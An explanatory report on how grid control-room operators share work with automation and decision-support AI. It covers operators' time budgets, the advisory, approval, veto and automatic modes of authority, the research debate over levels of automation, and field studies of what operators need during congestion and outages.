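# Human–machine teaming in power-system operation: when operators need information, how they intervene, and who has authority to act

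## How a grid control room works and where automation enters

Human–machine teaming in power-system operation is the division of work between the people who run an electricity grid from a control room and the software and devices that help them run it, or run parts of it alone. A grid's transmission network carries large amounts of power at high voltage from power plants towards towns and cities, and its distribution network delivers that power at lower voltage to homes and businesses. Operators in the control rooms of both networks watch measurements from the field and send commands to equipment that may be far away. Some of the machines they use only calculate or display information, while others warn, recommend actions or switch equipment on their own. Researchers study when operators need information, how they intervene, and what changes depending on whether a person, a machine or both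 may act.

### Why supply must match demand

Storing electricity in bulk is still expensive, so plants must produce most of it at the moment customers use it. Any mismatch changes the grid's frequency, the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second, which is normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Frequency rises when plants produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less, according to the *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by staff of FERC, the US federal energy regulator. Large deviations cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades. At very low frequency, automatic devices disconnect groups of customers to keep the rest of the grid from collapsing. The sudden loss of one big generator in Kentucky can make frequency dip from Miami to Toronto.

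NESO, the company that balances Great Britain's grid, gives a similar account in *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?*. When a generator fails, NESO's operators call on backup generation, known as reserve, which is sized according to the largest single source feeding the grid. Most of their work is more routine. Every half hour, plants and other participants submit prices for raising or lowering their output, and the operators choose the cheapest changes that keep frequency close to 50 hertz.

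### The desks and the people at them

IBEW Local 1245's *Inside NV Energy's Control Room* (2026), a friendly portrait by the operators' union, describes several jobs in the Reno control room that runs northern Nevada's grid. Balancing operators match generation and imports to demand. Transmission operators move power between substations and regions without overloading equipment. Distribution operators handle outages, caused for example by damaged underground equipment or a car hitting a pole, and agree each switching step with field crews. They can cut power to a whole neighbourhood to protect the public or a crew. The crews work near voltages of 14,000 to 500,000, and one lead operator said that the control room slows the job down when someone in the field sounds overwhelmed.

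Other countries split the work between companies. In Britain, NESO balances the system, while operators at another company switch the high-voltage lines and locate faults on more than 7,000 kilometres of overhead line, according to National Grid's *Our control centre*.

A typical control-room shift has only three to five people, who work twelve hours and alternate between days and nights, according to *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations* (Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon, 2021), a set of slides from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. NERC, the body that writes North America's reliability standards, requires certification for anyone at a real-time desk on the high-voltage grid (*Operating Personnel Credentials*). Reliability coordinators oversee whole regions, and the transmission companies in them must follow their directives.

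US operators usually come from line crews, substations or naval reactors rather than engineering degree programs, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024). They trust experience, written procedures and conversation, and they distrust new tools until the tools have proved consistent. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes French transmission operators as highly trained engineers. Marot works at RTE, the French transmission company. A tool that suits one of these groups may not suit the other.

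### Line limits, N−1 and congestion

Current heats a power line, and the heat grows with the square of the current. As the metal heats, it stretches and the line sags. If the line comes too close to a tree, it short-circuits. Engineers therefore give every line a thermal limit, often with a higher emergency limit that applies for only two or four hours. Transformers have limits too, because heat ages their insulation.

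Power spreads over every available path, so operators cannot send it along a chosen line. When one line drops out, its share moves to the others almost instantly, which may overload a line that had been within its limit and cause it to drop out too. Engineers call a chain of such failures a cascade.

Operators protect the grid with the N−1 rule, which requires it to survive the loss of any single element. Anderson and colleagues illustrate the rule on a simulated training grid, where three parallel lines join Seattle and Renton. One line is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. Neither is overloaded, but an experienced operator adds the two loads and sees that if either line fails, the other must carry about 140% of its limit, will trip, and may start a cascade. The simulation software calculates 134.8%, presumably because some of the power flows through other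 routes. The operator therefore has to act immediately, even though every line is still within its limit.

Grid operators call it congestion when a line or transformer carries, or is forecast to carry, more power than its limit allows. They find it with contingency analysis. The software takes a model of the present grid, removes one element, recalculates all the flows, then puts the element back and removes the next. North American rules require an assessment every 30 minutes. Most companies run one every five minutes, and a single run for the western interconnection can cover more than 9,000 cases. Anderson and colleagues point out weaknesses in the method. It assumes that the grid settles smoothly into its new state, and it generally does not follow a cascade beyond the initial loss.

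After a real failure, operators have at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back within normal limits and make it able to withstand the next failure. They have 15 minutes for limits whose breach could cause instability or cascading outages.

### Remedial actions

A remedial action is a step that relieves a problem on the grid. Operators try free actions first, such as switching a line in or out of service. This changes the paths open to the power, and taking one line out can relieve another. Operators then turn to actions that cost money. Redispatch lowers the output of a plant on the sending side of the bottleneck and raises the output of another on the receiving side. Curtailment holds wind or solar plants below what they could produce. The rules allow load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off customers, only when nothing else will keep the grid within its limits.

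Operators in Ohio used that last resort in June 2022. Before a severe storm arrived during a heatwave, the reliability coordinator cancelled 22 planned maintenance outages to keep the grid as strong as possible. The storm still brought down dozens of lines. Operators then cut 500 megawatts of demand pre-emptively, because their simulations showed that further failures could set off a cascade.

Marot and colleagues wrote in 2020 that operators mostly choose actions by hand, thinking of a solution from experience and testing it in a simulator. According to Anderson and colleagues, US operators usually test one candidate at a time until one works, whereas an optimiser would compare many. Decision-support tools, which analyse the grid and offer options, are meant to help with this choice.

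Actions also differ in how long they take to work. Switching is quick, a gas turbine may start within minutes, and a steam plant can need several hours. Lead time, the time between a warning and the last moment to act, therefore limits which actions operators can use. Half an hour is enough to open a breaker but not to start a cold steam plant.

### From milliseconds to the day ahead

| Time scale | What happens | Who or what acts |
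|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to about a second | Relays detect a short circuit and trip breakers; spinning turbines resist the change in frequency and their governors adjust power | Devices alone |
| Seconds to a minute or two | Breakers reclose in case the fault has cleared; central software adjusts the output of plants | Automation, while operators watch |
| Minutes to half an hour | Contingency results arrive; someone must switch, redispatch or shed load | Operators, with software |
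| Four to 24 hours ahead | Plans for available lines and plants | Planning staff and operators |
| A day or more ahead | Demand forecasts; approval of maintenance outages | Planning staff |

People play no part in the top row. A relay, which senses a fault and trips a circuit breaker, and a governor, which works like the speed control on a truck engine, both finish before an operator can react. Much of the second row is also too fast for anyone to diagnose a problem, test a remedy and telephone a neighbour. In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the cascade of generator disconnections and voltage rises took less than 90 seconds, the trade publication Enlit reported from the European factual account. In its final findings, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission companies, attributed the blackout to a mixture of causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage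 control. Anything people could have done about those had to happen mostly before the cascade began.

### Conventional automation, optimisation and AI

Grids have used automation for decades, and most of it is not AI. Relays, governors and reclosing breakers follow fixed settings, as do remedial action schemes, which automatically take steps like those above. Under NERC's definition, quoted in Brattle's *Remedial Action Schemes RAS to Quickly and Affordably Connect New Generation* (2026), such a scheme detects conditions that engineers specified in advance and then disconnects plants or customers or reconfigures the network. Marot, Kelly and colleagues observe in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (2022) that operators have handed over plant-by-plant balancing and much reconnection of lines to automation, but still do planned switching and handle emergencies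 by hand.

Optimisation is a separate tradition. An engineer specifies a goal, such as the lowest cost, and the limits the plan must respect, and an algorithm searches for the best plan. Grid companies use it to decide which plants run and at what output. Contingency analysis is simulation, as distinct from automation or optimisation. It calculates how the grid would behave and leaves the choice to the operator.

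AI today mostly means machine learning, in which a system's behaviour comes from patterns in past or simulated data. An operator can look up the setting that makes a relay trip, but a neural network has no equivalent written rule, so it is harder to predict how it will behave on a grid unlike those in its training data. Anderson and colleagues gave constant changes in grid layout as the reason few, if any, AI tools for contingency analysis had reached control rooms by August 2024, although researchers had proposed them since the 1970s. Machine learning has been easier to introduce in forecasting. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid company ERCOT, argues for using it there and for real-time recommendations to operators, which some control rooms now use.

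### Four modes of authority

What a machine is allowed to do with an answer is separate from how it reaches that answer. Authority is the right to make an action happen or to stop it, and it comes from rules and from the system's settings. Four modes describe most control-room situations, though other industries use finer scales, such as the standard six-level scale for cars. An invented example shows how the four modes differ.

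At 14:00, a forecast shows that a line will exceed its limit at 14:20. Opening one breaker would shift enough power to a parallel route to prevent this, and the switching takes two minutes, which leaves 18 minutes to decide. The software has identified the breaker, but a field crew has just phoned the operator to report an overheating joint on the parallel route, and nobody has entered the report into any system.

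In advisory mode the machine recommends an action, and the operator decides and acts. She sees the suggestion, remembers the joint, and lowers a plant's output instead. This takes time, and if phone calls keep her busy past 14:18, the line overloads.

Approval mode saves her some of that work. The machine prepares the switching and carries it out only after she agrees. If she misses the prompt, the overload still happens, and if she approves too hastily, the switching now sends extra current through the bad joint.

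Under veto mode, the machine acts after a set delay, say ten minutes, unless the operator stops it. If a long telephone call keeps her from objecting before 14:10, the machine prevents the overload but also sends power along the damaged route.

In automatic mode, the breaker opens at 14:00 and she is notified. She can reverse the switching, but only after the joint has begun to carry more current. If the line had been minutes from tripping with no crew anywhere near, automatic mode would have been the best of the four.

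Marot and colleagues suggested in 2022 that designers keep operator confirmation for nontrivial decisions and drop it where speed matters or where the process has repeatedly produced the expected result. They also expected confirmation to improve operators' understanding of the situation, which is plausible, but they were making proposals and did not test this.

### Losing track, and trusting too much or too little

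Situation awareness is knowing the grid's present state, what it means and what is likely to happen next. On the Seattle–Renton lines, an operator perceives that one line is out and two are at 70%, understands that neither has room for the other's load, and projects an overload if one fails. NERC's guideline *SA for System Operators* adds questions about colleagues, such as what they are doing now and what they will do next. Once software can switch equipment, operators need to know the same things about the software.

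An operator is "out of the loop" when she has lost track of the system because a machine has been doing the work. If a program adjusts voltages all night and fails at six in the morning, the operator must take over without knowing which equipment it switched in or why. Andersen and colleagues, in their 2021 slides, warn that such failures are hard to detect and that operators' skills also fade. The phrase is ambiguous, and *Humanwashing* (2026), a paper on loose talk of humans "in the loop", separates a loop of information from a loop of control. An operator who has ten minutes to object before a breaker opens is in the control loop. If she does not know why it is about to open, she is outside the information loop, and her veto is of little use.

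Over-reliance means following or trusting a machine when it is wrong. For example, contingency analysis depends on correct data about which breakers are open. If that data is wrong, the analysis may report no problem. An operator who accepts this result without noticing that the measured flows are inconsistent has relied on the analysis too much.

Under-reliance means trusting automation too little, and false alarms are a common cause. After a night of alarms from a faulty sensor, an operator may dismiss a real overload alarm, or redo by hand a calculation the software got right, and run out of time to act.

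## Models of how much time an operator has and who should act

### The time condition

An operator can save an overloaded line only if she finishes in time. She has to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide on a remedial action and switch the equipment, and together these steps must take less time than the grid allows:

detection + diagnosis + decision + switching < time until the line trips

Suppose a line will trip after 15 minutes of overload. An operator notices the alarm within 1 minute, takes 4 minutes to find the cause, spends 4 more testing a remedy in the simulator, and needs 2 to switch. That totals 11 minutes, leaving 4 to spare. If the first remedy fails in the simulator, testing another brings the total to 15 and the line trips. Slow remedies also leave her less time. A gas turbine that needs 5 minutes to raise its output, for example, has to start by minute 10.

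The 15 minutes depend on how fast the line heats. Anghel, Werley and Motter, in *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, treated a line as a thin rod that the current heats and the wind cools. After a jump in flow, the rod's temperature climbs quickly at first and then levels off towards a new equilibrium. If that equilibrium is hotter than the line can stand, the line fails on the way up. Solving their equation for the moment of failure gives

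t = τ × ln[(Te − T0) / (Te − Tc)]

where T0 is the line's temperature when the flow jumps, Tc is the temperature at which it fails, Te is the temperature it would eventually reach at the new flow, and τ is the time it needs to cover about 63% of the way there.

A hypothetical line has a τ of 15 minutes and settles 50°C above the surrounding air when it carries exactly its limit. It is carrying 80% of its limit when a neighbouring line fails. If the first line's flow jumps to 110%, it fails after 15 minutes. At 120% it lasts 9 minutes, and at 140% less than 5. A jump from 70% to 140%, like the one that threatened the Seattle–Renton lines, would leave a little over 6 minutes. An operator who needs 11 minutes can therefore save the line at 110% but not at 120%. For larger overloads she has to act before the neighbouring line fails, which the N−1 rule is meant to ensure.

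An operator whose average response time is shorter than the deadline can still miss it, because response times vary. If her response times averaged 11 minutes and followed an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, she would miss a 15-minute deadline about 26% of the time.

Diagnosis is likely to take longest when a machine has been doing the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on conventional automation in process plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) observed that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who takes over from a failed machine gets no such period and has to act on very little information. Four minutes for diagnosis may be realistic for an operator who has been switching that part of the grid all evening, but it is optimistic for one who has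 only been watching.

Bainbridge also argued that who should act depends on how quickly a failure develops. If a process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". In between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised heavily on a realistic simulator, and if there are more steps than they can manage, the machine should take some of them. She drew on earlier research and ran no experiment of her own, but her division suits the grid well because relays already handle the fastest faults without operators.

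### Operators inside blackout simulations

Engineers simulate blackouts to estimate how often they will happen and how large they will be. Many of their models left out the time an operator needs. *Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach* (Schläpfer, Kessler and Kröger, 2012) includes this time by giving each control area a simulated operator. When a line between two areas overloads, both operators receive an alarm and take 2 minutes to contact each other. The operator responsible for the line then needs time to solve the problem, and the researchers can vary how long this takes. After that, an optimiser calculates the smallest change in power-plant output that clears the overload, and cuts off customers only as a last resort.

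The modelled operator is slow, but she always receives the alarm and always finds the best remedy. The plants follow her instructions instantly because the model leaves out the time they need to change their output.

Their rule for when a line trips matters as much as their rule for the operator. Each line has a random tripping point between 100% and 140% of its limit. A line at a steady 110% has a one-in-four chance of tripping, and otherwise the overload never trips it, however long the operator takes. A delay therefore does harm only if the flow keeps rising in the meantime. In the heating model of Anghel and colleagues, the same steady overload would take the line out of service after some minutes. Two simulations could therefore give different estimates of the harm a slow operator does because they model line tripping differently.

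Schläpfer and colleagues first ran their model without an operator, on a standard test grid with 120 lines. When they raised demand and plant capacity by 20%, large blackouts became much more frequent. At still higher loading, most of the increase came from overloaded lines that tripped and split the grid into pieces, events an operator could in principle prevent.

Anghel and colleagues modeled an operator who can make mistakes. Her response time is random, and her remedy is sometimes poor, either because the software that estimates the grid's present state has failed or because she misjudges how serious the overload is. The researchers also asked how much overload a grid company should tolerate before it sheds load. A low tolerance cuts off customers early but stops cascades from spreading, while a high tolerance usually spares customers but risks a larger blackout. The model can be used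 to compare such settings, but not to determine how often a company's operators misjudge an overload. The researchers had not checked even the model's rate of random line failures against utilities' experience.

On distribution grids, an operator's delay mostly lengthens outages that have already begun. In *The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution* (2016), researchers simulated failures of electrical and communication equipment and drew the operators' response time at random. Interruptions lasted longer when the average response was slower, but the simulated failures were so far apart that operators never had to handle two at once. The researchers expected that on a large grid a new failure could occur while operators were still deciding how to handle the last one. Storms also cause overlapping failures, so the model probably understates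 how much slow decisions prolong outages during storms.

Clearing one overload in time may also not be enough, because another problem can have its own deadline. *Resilience Analysis and Cascading Failure Modeling of Power Systems under Extreme Temperatures* (2020) describes a typical run in which an overloaded line trips after about 13 minutes and a second line follows 54 seconds later. About two minutes after that, the simulated operator redispatches plants and clears an overload on a third line. About 24 minutes later, a generator trips because of over-excitation, a voltage problem that the redispatch had not dealt with. The cascade then spreads until 19 lines and 14 generators are out.

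The operators' delay is an input to all these simulations. They can show what happens to the grid if operators take 5 minutes or 20, but studies of people are needed to establish which is realistic.

### When approval is worth the wait

Machines act faster than people, so the reason to ask a person first is that the machine can be wrong. A simple calculation, original to this report and using invented figures, illustrates when approval mode is better than automatic mode.

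A fault has cut off 1,000 customers, and restoration software proposes to reroute power to them. Grid companies measure the harm in customer-minutes of interruption, the number of customers without power multiplied by the minutes each was without it. The calculation needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the machine's action is wrong.
- H is the harm a wrong action does, here 100,000 customer-minutes (say 2,000 customers without power for 50 minutes).
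- q is the chance that the reviewing operator catches a wrong action, here 0.7.
- C is the cost of the delay while she reviews, here 5,000 (1,000 customers waiting 5 more minutes).
- f is the chance that she rejects a right action, here 0.05.
- L is the cost of that rejection, here 10,000 (another 10 minutes while she finds an alternative).

In automatic mode the expected harm is p·H. In approval mode the customers pay C every time. They also suffer the wrong actions she misses, which cost p·(1−q)·H on average, and the right actions she rejects, which cost (1−p)·f·L. Subtracting one total from the other shows that approval is better when

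p·q·H > C + (1−p)·f·L

With these figures, the condition becomes 70,000p > 5,000 + 500(1−p), which holds when p is above about 7.8%. The company should therefore have an operator approve the software's actions if the software is wrong more often than about once in 13 faults. If it is wrong only 2% of the time, requiring approval adds about 4,100 customer-minutes per fault.

| Situation | Break-even p |
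|---|---|
| Figures above | 7.8% |
| Tired reviewer who catches only 40% of wrong actions | 13.6% |
| Tired reviewer who also rejects 15% of right actions | 15.7% |
| Faster fault, where the review delay costs 20,000 | 29.1% |
| Faster fault and a reviewer who catches 40% | 50.6% |
| Wrong action does ten times the harm | 0.8% |

A tired reviewer raises the break-even point, so the machine must be wrong more often before it is worth asking her. The company could respond by switching to automatic mode or by improving the review with a clearer display or a fresher operator. A faster fault raises the break-even point more. Once the harm from delay exceeds q·H, here 70,000, requiring approval is worse than acting automatically even if the machine is always wrong, because waiting does more harm than the reviewer can prevent. In the last row, by contrast, a wrong action could black out a city,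 so asking first makes sense even for very reliable software, provided there is time.

The same calculation roughly applies to veto mode, where C comes from the fixed delay. If the operator is busy on the phone, the action goes ahead, so q has to account for the chance that she looks at all.

The inequality treats p as constant, but p varies from case to case. In the earlier example of the overheating joint, the operator knew something the software did not, so the chance of a wrong action was far higher than the software's average error rate. To find real values of C, researchers could start with outage records from grid companies that have used both modes.

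A more awkward problem is that p and q are probably linked. Bainbridge argued that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. If she is right, reviewers are least likely to notice errors made by the most reliable machines, so q falls as p falls. A company might then measure a small p across many faults, assume a q of 0.7 from tests in which errors were common, and overestimate the value of approval.

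### Levels of automation

Bainbridge's ironies of automation all come from the tasks left to the operator. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable still leaves them the tasks he cannot work out how to automate. Their manual skills fade without use, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a screen for only about half an hour if little happens on it. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, then asks a person to check those decisions. That person cannot redo the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Finally, the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

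Other researchers tried to make such warnings precise enough to guide design. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four kinds: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. Contingency analysis automates much of the analysis, advisory mode also suggests an action, and automatic mode takes over all four kinds of work. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers judge each combination by its effects on operators' workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then consider how reliable the machine is and how serious its errors would be.

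Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested a ten-level scale from manual control to full automation. Thirty university students played a simple computer game, eliminating coloured boxes before they reached the centre of the screen. The amount of automated help varied, and in some trials the automation failed and left the student in control for a minute.

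Students handled the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the machine helped carry it out. They recovered more slowly from failures if they had been queuing boxes for the machine, perhaps because they were thinking about future boxes when it stopped. An operator who has approved a long sequence of switching steps could be similarly slow to recover if the automation fails. Students understood the state of the game better, however, when the machine shared or took over the choice of strategy, even under full automation, apparently because they had less to do.

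Later researchers combined 18 such experiments and found that more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses seemed most likely when machines selected actions as well as analysing information. For a grid company, that is the difference between a display of overloads and a tool that recommends a remedy, so on this theory even advisory mode carries some risk.

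### Whether the theory holds in real control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have spent two decades on nuclear simulator studies, think designers should consider abandoning levels of automation. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their expertise. In the studies with pilots, air traffic controllers and soldiers, most correlations between the degree of automation and the results were zero. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the scoring method recorded differences that were not statistically significant as zero, so a small study could produce a zero even if automation did have an effect.

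They also doubted that real work has a level of automation at all. Several airlines wrote policies around a strict hierarchy of autopilot levels and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that do not fit a hierarchy. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a similar problem in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides on four of their laboratory's studies. They took six realistic nuclear scenarios that plant experts had ranked as high or low in automation, and tried to confirm the rankings from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. Grid control rooms would be at least as hard to rank, since relays, frequency control and a recommendation tool may all be operating during the same fault.

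In another of the four studies, in 2009, researchers looked directly for operators who were out of the loop. Conventional automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators, who were not used to automation that ran the whole plant, stepped in when systems failed. To find out-of-the-loop cases, the researchers used measures of awareness and performance, video, interviews, and buttons that a process expert pressed when a crew seemed to have lost track. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the crew was in the loop. After specialists examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the performance losses they had expected were absent.

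Their main controlled evidence comes from Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed operating crews used a computer system that guided them through test procedures on a reactor's pressure relief system in a full simulator. The researchers compared manual work with three degrees of automation. In the failure scenarios, a valve would not close. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure.

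Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who had produced the combined analysis of 18 experiments, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the nuclear study had not tested their claim. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails or gives bad advice, but in the study the valve failed while the computer guiding the crew kept working. They also objected that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were at the time, that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the study had no measure of routine performance. The operators' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, which fits the theory.

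The objection about the valve is the strongest, and it also applies to the grid. If a line trips while the software is working properly, the operator is in the same position as the nuclear crews, whose results are mildly reassuring. But if the software has the wrong breaker positions and recommends a harmful switching step, she faces the danger that Wickens and colleagues describe, which the valve experiment did not cover. Evidence for that danger comes mostly from students doing simple tasks. None of these experiments involved grid operators or AI.

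David Kaber, whose 2018 article had prompted the critique, agreed that the evidence was inconsistent but defended the levels as "handy" and the best that researchers could offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts badly is not very handy. In slides from a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) recommended using the levels early in a design to list possible divisions of work and project their results. For the later stages, he suggested other methods, such as testing prototypes and observing users. That seems a fair use of the levels, since the four modes of authority help a grid company describe its choices but do not predict how its operators will perform.

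Some designers now want the mode to change with conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), written by people from grid companies, universities and other organisations, proposes a function that selects how the AI and the operator work together according to the situation. In the terms of the inequality, such software could ask for approval when p is high and there is time to wait, and act alone when C is rising. The operator would then also have to know which mode is in force, and finding out would use some of the time available to act.

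## What operators say and show they need, and when

Models of grid operation usually represent operators only by a response time and assume they already have the information they need. Researchers can learn what information operators need, and when they look for it, by observing them at work or interviewing them. Most such studies are small, and most concern conventional automation and displays. One of the few about AI comes from TenneT, the company that runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany.

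### Uncertainty falls as time pressure rises

TenneT's operators use GridOptions, an AI-based decision-support tool that recommends remedial actions up to 24 hours ahead. Information flows only from the tool to the operator. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026), Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos set out to design a tool that the operator could also steer. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, they had senior and regional operators voice their reasoning as they made decisions. They do not report how many operators took part.

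Koster and colleagues inferred from what operators said that their decisions depended on how much time they had and how far they could trust the forecast, but the study measured neither. A day ahead, an operator has plenty of time, but weather forecasts disagree and she cannot be sure which line will overload. Near real time, she knows where the congestion is but has only minutes to clear it. A warning 20 hours ahead leaves time to start a steam plant that needs several hours, but the wind that would have caused the overload may never arrive, so a longer lead time is not always better.

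Koster and colleagues therefore designed a different way of working for real time, for the hours before it (intraday) and for the day ahead. They described each one with the Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson developed for work that people share with automatic systems. The analyst draws the work on a sheet that resembles a musical score, with time running from left to right. Each mark is a point at which the operator or the software perceives, decides or acts, and the software has extra marks for presenting results and making suggestions. The height of a mark shows how abstract the matter is, on six levels:

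- Physical: the location and state of lines, transformers and breakers.
- Implementation: a specific sequence of steps, the limits it must respect and the colleagues who will carry it out.
- Generic: a reusable plan, such as a way to reconfigure a substation, that the operator adapts to the case.
- Values: how safe and efficient an option is, and how heavy the operator's workload is.
- Goals: what the operator wants to achieve, such as having a backup plan.
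- Frames: the kind of situation she is in, such as congestion, a voltage problem or maintenance.

### The real-time pattern, step by step

The real-time pattern begins when an element of the grid fails without warning.

| Step | Who | Mark | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software | Perceives | Detects the failure and a severe breach of safety limits | Physical to values |
| 2 | Software | Suggests | Signals that the breach is urgent | Values |
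| 3 | Operator | Perceives | Reads the notification and identifies the problem | Values |
| 4 | Operator | Decides | Concludes that she must act immediately | Values |
| 5 | Operator | Perceives | Looks at remedies that earlier N−1 calculations produced | Implementation |
| 6 | Operator | Decides | Chooses to check quickly, with the latest data, whether the grid could survive a further failure | Implementation |
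| 7 | Operator | Acts | Restricts the search, for example to one region and under five minutes | Physical |
| 8 | Software | Acts | Runs the restricted search | Physical |
| 9 | Software | Presents | Shows the options and their trade-offs | Physical |
| 10 | Operator | Perceives | Judges how well each option works | Values |
| 11 | Operator | Decides | Picks a plan that clears the congestion and holds up if another element fails | Values |

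The operator makes all three decisions and carries out the plan she picks, so this is advisory mode. She contributes to the search by narrowing it, which lets the software finish sooner.

A five-minute search is still long in some emergencies. An operator would have time for it if a line were going to trip in 15 minutes, but with only six minutes, she would have about one minute left for everything else. In that case she would have to rely on the remedies in step 5, which someone must have calculated before the failure.

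### Planning hours and a day ahead

In the intraday pattern, the software shows that congestion is likely and the operator builds a plan step by step. She notices that the best proposed remedies share one substation configuration, so she keeps that configuration fixed and asks for a new search on a second substation. Some congestion remains, so she keeps both configurations fixed and searches again. This gives her a staggered plan, a set of actions she can take one after another as the forecast becomes more certain. She then has the software repeat the calculation with each new forecast and alert her when the plan stops working well enough. At this stage, that alert is more useful to her than another warning about congestion she has already planned for.

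In the day-ahead pattern, four forecasts all show congestion but differ on where and how bad it will be. The operator picks two that diverge and requests remedies for each. The remedies differ, so she has the software test each set against the other forecast and finds some that help in both cases. She arranges these in stages and, since there is still time, waits to see how the plan holds up. Her marks on the sheet reach the level of frames because she first has to work out what kind of problem she has. They never reach that level in the real-time pattern.

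Koster had worked on such patterns in a master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), drawing on observation. The 2026 paper adds a sketch of an interface with a timeline running 48 hours ahead, but the patterns remain designs, and no operator used the interface to solve a problem. Nobody has tested whether an operator facing a sudden failure would stop to restrict a search or take the first remedy on the list.

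### Nordic operators and the 15-minute market

For *Being in Control*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Svensson (2025) asked a wider group how control-room work is changing, mostly through conventional automation and new market rules. Svensson interviewed 18 people in the Nordic countries for about an hour each. They came from transmission, hydropower, nuclear power and related research, and nine had worked as operators. Another 15 people in the control rooms of Nordic transmission companies answered a questionnaire.

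Interviewees in transmission and hydropower said that unpredictable wind and solar output had pushed decisions closer to the hour of operation. The Nordic electricity market is also moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods. One respondent who balances supply and demand wrote that everything would have to be automated, because nobody could repeat today's manual steps every 15 minutes.

Automation may also move some decisions earlier. An interviewee from a transmission company expected that once software does the balancing, operators will have to decide on its input data beforehand. They would need to know how good a forecast is before the software uses it. Respondents already spend much of their time checking forecasts and figures, and one wanted to calculate once and then trust the process. Another saw a conflict between watching the grid now and preparing for tomorrow. The TenneT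 patterns would give such people more control, but also more planning work when they are already busy.

Nine of the 15 respondents were dissatisfied with their current tools and four were satisfied, but nine were optimistic about more automation and 12 expected it to make their work more efficient. These figures are rough, since even in a random sample, nine out of 15 would fit a true share anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths. This sample was not random, and Svensson could not establish how many people had received the questionnaire. The respondents' reasons are more informative. They described, for example, tools that arrive with bugs and without training, and tools that a company developed with little say from the people who use them.

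### What distribution operators watch during an outage

When a tree brings down a distribution line, the operator may know within seconds that customers have lost power, but not exactly where the line broke or why. Burnham, Stamber and colleagues studied this work at Green Mountain Power, Vermont's largest electricity company, for the 2016 Sandia National Laboratories report *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)*. They observed and interviewed 14 operators in two control rooms, concentrating on switching. Most switching is planned, so that crews can do maintenance. When an unexpected outage requires unplanned switching, the operator has to locate the fault, find another route for the power and coordinate the repair.

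The researchers listed ten kinds of cue that operators use during unplanned switching. Alarms reach them on the computer, the printer and the control board, and range from emergencies to nuisances. The board also shows current outages and helps them judge how many customers are affected and how to reroute power. Customers, managers and field crews phone them, and crews also call by radio. Operators check the weather outside, forecasts and news, security cameras, email and what their colleagues are doing. They also consider the time of day, because crews work scheduled shifts in the daytime and customers use most power between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m.

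Software that restores power automatically has only some of this information. It works from measurements and a model of the network, so it would normally lack anything a crew has just reported by radio. Burnham and colleagues found that operators and crews depend on each other throughout a restoration. The operator sees the whole network, while the crew sees the broken equipment. The researchers expected FLISR, the software that finds faults and reroutes power, to change this relationship, but they had not observed such a change.

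They also reconstructed the timeline of an incident that operators remembered well and that the company's data supported. Another example came from the records of SCADA, the system that collects measurements and sends switching commands. A recloser, a breaker that can close again automatically after a fault, failed, and the breaker upstream of it opened without an operator's command. An operator sent a first remote switching command about 75 minutes later and a second 45 minutes after that. Service was back about 15 minutes after the second command. The operators probably spent much of the first 75 minutes waiting for a crew to find the fault, although the command records cannot confirm this.

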